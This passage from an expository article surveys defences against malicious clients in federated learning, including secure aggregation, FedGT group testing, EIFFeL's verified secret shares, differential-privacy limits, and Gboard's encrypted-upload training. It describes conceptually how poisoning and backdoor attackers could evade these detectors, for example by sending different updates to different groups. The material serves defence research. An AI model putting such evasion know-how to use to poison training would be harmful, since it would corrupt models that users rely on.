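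This evidence contains no documented attack on a deployed federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their attacks on public datasets because the data in real federations are proprietary. A lack of reports would be some evidence against crude attacks, since users would notice if a keyboard suddenly stopped making sensible suggestions. It would be much weaker evidence against subtle attacks, because an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%, and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Operators may also keep incidents private. A lack of reports also could not establish a detector's true positive rate, because nobody knows how many malicious clients took part.

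### What secure aggregation hides

Krum, FLDetector and ByMI compare individual clients' updates. Many deployed systems hide these updates from the server because an update can reveal private details of the client's data. In a common form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 2, 3 and 10. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 70. In each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the number. The server receives

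A: 2 + 50 + 20 = 72

B: 3 − 50 + 70 = 23

C: 10 − 20 − 70 = −80

These add up to 15, the sum of the original updates. The real protocol does the same for every parameter, using arithmetic that makes each masked value look random.

The server learns the same sum whether client A sends 10 and client C sends 2, or A sends 2 and C sends 10, so no detector it runs can tell which client sent the large update. The total variation distance between the two cases is zero, so the impossibility argument applies even though the two updates are very different.

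*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google introduced secure aggregation in its keyboard. By 2024, according to Daly and colleagues, the protocol could combine updates with millions of parameters from thousands of clients per round. Secure aggregation makes a limit on update length harder to enforce. Honest clients can shorten their own updates, but the server cannot see whether a malicious client has done so.

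### Testing overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) gives the server several smaller sums of client updates instead of one large one. The idea comes from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture, so that a negative result clears all of them.

Suppose five clients are tested in two groups, the first containing clients 1, 2 and 4 and the second containing clients 2, 3 and 5. Each client has a 10% chance of being malicious, independently of the others, and the tests are always correct. If only the first group tests positive, clients 2, 3 and 5 are benign because the second group tested negative. Clients 1 and 4 then each have about a 53% chance of being malicious.

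If both groups test positive, client 2, which is in both, could be responsible for both results. Otherwise, each group must contain at least one other attacker, which is less likely. Client 2 therefore has about a 75% chance of being malicious, and each of the others has about a 20% chance. Flagging only client 2 is the best guess, but client 2 would be benign about a quarter of the time.

FedGT identifies malicious clients from the results of the group tests, a step known as decoding, and allows for errors in those tests. The number of attackers isn't known in advance, so FedGT estimates it from the number of groups that test negative. According to Xhemrishi and colleagues, FedGT flags every client if every group tests positive.

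The largest experiment in the FedGT paper divided 30 clients, six of them malicious, into 12 overlapping groups of six. The malicious clients trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 data with falsified labels. Against a targeted attack, one version of FedGT protected the model almost as well as a server that already knew which clients were malicious, and better than RFA, which computes a geometric median through secure aggregation. Against an attack on overall accuracy, all three performed similarly. These results measure the quality of the model and don't show how many honest clients FedGT flagged.

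Tests with 15 clients suggest that false alarms can lower a model's accuracy. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, one version of the FedGT defence cut the targeted attack's success from 38.4% to 5.3%, but overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% without a defence. On skin images, where clients' data differed, accuracy averaged over the diagnoses was 54.9% with the same version and 60.3% without a defence. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT can mistake honest clients with unusual data for attackers.

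The group test in these experiments also needs trusted data. The server evaluates each group's model on 100 clean examples, then clusters the groups by their results and by the main direction in which their models differ. It treats the best-performing cluster as free of attackers. Another test could replace this one without changing the decoding. Xhemrishi and colleagues say that FedGT needs no tuning, but they used a different clustering threshold for the skin images.

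Summing over fewer clients reduces privacy. In the five-client example, each update is hidden among three updates instead of five. The server can also subtract one group's sum from the other's, so the designer has to check that no such combination isolates a smaller set of clients. In the 30-client experiment, privacy is equivalent to that of secure aggregation over six clients.

FedGT assumes that attackers falsify their data but otherwise follow the protocol. A client that broke the protocol could put a harmful update into one group and a harmless one into another, which would mislead the decoder. The experiments tested the groups in only one round, so an attacker that behaved well in that round would remain in training.

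### Proving that a hidden update follows a rule

Cryptography can check an update without revealing it. In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the server publishes a rule, such as a maximum length, and each client proves that its hidden update satisfies the rule. The other clients help verify the proof.

A client splits every number in its update into shares, one for each participant. To share the number 5 among four participants, the client chooses a random line that passes through 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 2x, and hands out its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 7, 9, 11 and 13. One share reveals nothing about the 5, but any two determine the line and therefore the 5. If a malicious participant reports 20 instead of 9, the other three shares still lie on one line, which exposes the error. With only three shares, 7, 20 and 11, every pair would give a different line and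 nobody could tell which share was false.

EIFFeL uses curves of higher degree to withstand more attackers. The participants verify the proof and add up the valid updates using only shares. The theorem requires fewer than (n − 1)/3 malicious clients, with that limit rounded down, so it allows at most 32 among 100. If between one third and one half of the clients are malicious, the published version can detect an invalid update but cannot remove it.

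Within this limit, EIFFeL accepts every honest client's update, and the chance that it accepts a rule-breaking one is negligible, around one in a trillion in the experiments. It needs no records of past behaviour, but clients must register identities. The server gets only a partial list of malicious clients, because some may submit valid updates and misbehave elsewhere in the protocol.

EIFFeL's guarantee against false alarms assumes that every honest update satisfies the rule. If the maximum length is 5, EIFFeL rejects an honest update of length 6 from a hospital with unusual patients, but accepts an attacker's update of length 4.9 that points in a harmful direction. The proof covers only the update, so it cannot show that the training data were honest. The server also needs a clean public dataset to choose the threshold, and the experiments used one with 10,000 examples.

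EIFFeL is practical for moderate numbers of clients and small updates. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a round took 2.4 seconds for updates of 1,000 numbers. To check a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters, the researchers first compressed each update to 10,000 numbers, which reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points. Each client then transferred 132 megabytes per round. This amount grows with the square of the number of clients if the malicious share stays the same. With 1,000 clients, even updates of 1,000 numbers would require about 1.3 gigabytes per client.

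### Noise added for privacy

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but the sum or the finished model may still reveal something about a client. User-level differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. For any two datasets that one client might hold, the probability of any published result must satisfy

P(result with one dataset) ≤ e^ε · P(result with the other) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

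Malicious clients are harder to detect when clients add noise to their updates before the server examines them. Suppose malicious updates differ from honest ones by two standard deviations in one direction. The best test that flags 5% of honest clients catches about 64% of the attackers. If every client adds noise three times as large as the natural variation, the difference shrinks to 0.63 standard deviations and the test catches about 16%. Attackers can also leave out their own noise, and Takagi and Hasegawa point out that this weakens everyone else's privacy.

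In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026), a trusted server adds the noise after combining the updates. The paper proves that for some learning problems the expected squared gradient of any private method is at least a constant times

f·G²/n + (1 + f/n) · d·G²·log(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

Here f of the n clients are malicious, d is the number of parameters, and G² bounds the differences between honest clients. The first term is familiar and comes from not knowing whether an unusual minority is honest. The second comes from protecting privacy, and malicious clients increase it.

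With 1,000 clients, 10,000 parameters, G = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the privacy term is 0.46 without attackers, ignoring the unknown constant. With 100 attackers, it rises to about 0.62, and the first term adds 0.10. With ten times as many clients and the same malicious share, the privacy term falls to about 0.006, while the first term stays at 0.10. Adding clients can therefore make the privacy term small, but it does not remove the ambiguity about unusual clients.

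The proof of the combined loss in model quality uses two situations that no private algorithm can tell apart, although their best models differ. The proof limits how good the published model can be, but not how accurately the server can detect attackers. The trusted server sees every update before it adds noise, so it could run a detector internally.

Differential privacy can limit detection if the server publishes the detector's results, because the definition covers everything the server publishes. If ε = 1 and the server wrongly lists a client with ordinary data as malicious 1% of the time, it can list an honest client with very unusual data at most about 2.7% of the time (e^ε times 1%), plus δ. A client that falsifies its data but follows the protocol sends the same messages as an honest client with those data, so the same limit applies to how often the server can list the attacker. At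 a high ε, the limit has no practical effect. The Gboard models that Daly and colleagues described in 2024 had ε values from 0.994 to 13.69, and at the upper end e^ε is about 880,000.

### Training on encrypted uploads

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Gboard's newer production training system, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, changing what an attacker can send. Secure hardware on the server decrypts the data and trains the model, running only programs that appear in a public log. In the older system, a phone could contribute only once in a set period, for example 144 hours. The newer system collects the uploads before training starts and schedules their use itself.

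A phone in this system does not compute gradients, so a malicious one can upload false data but cannot submit an arbitrary gradient. A program inside the secure hardware could compare users' contributions and discard suspicious ones, which is impossible when the server sees only a sum. The operator would see only what the program released, and the program's author is responsible for anonymising that output.

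Institutions can use secure hardware on the client side. Intel's OpenFL system, which Daly and colleagues mention as earlier work, lets the server check what code a client ran before accepting its update. An institution could still pass this check by running the correct code on falsified records.
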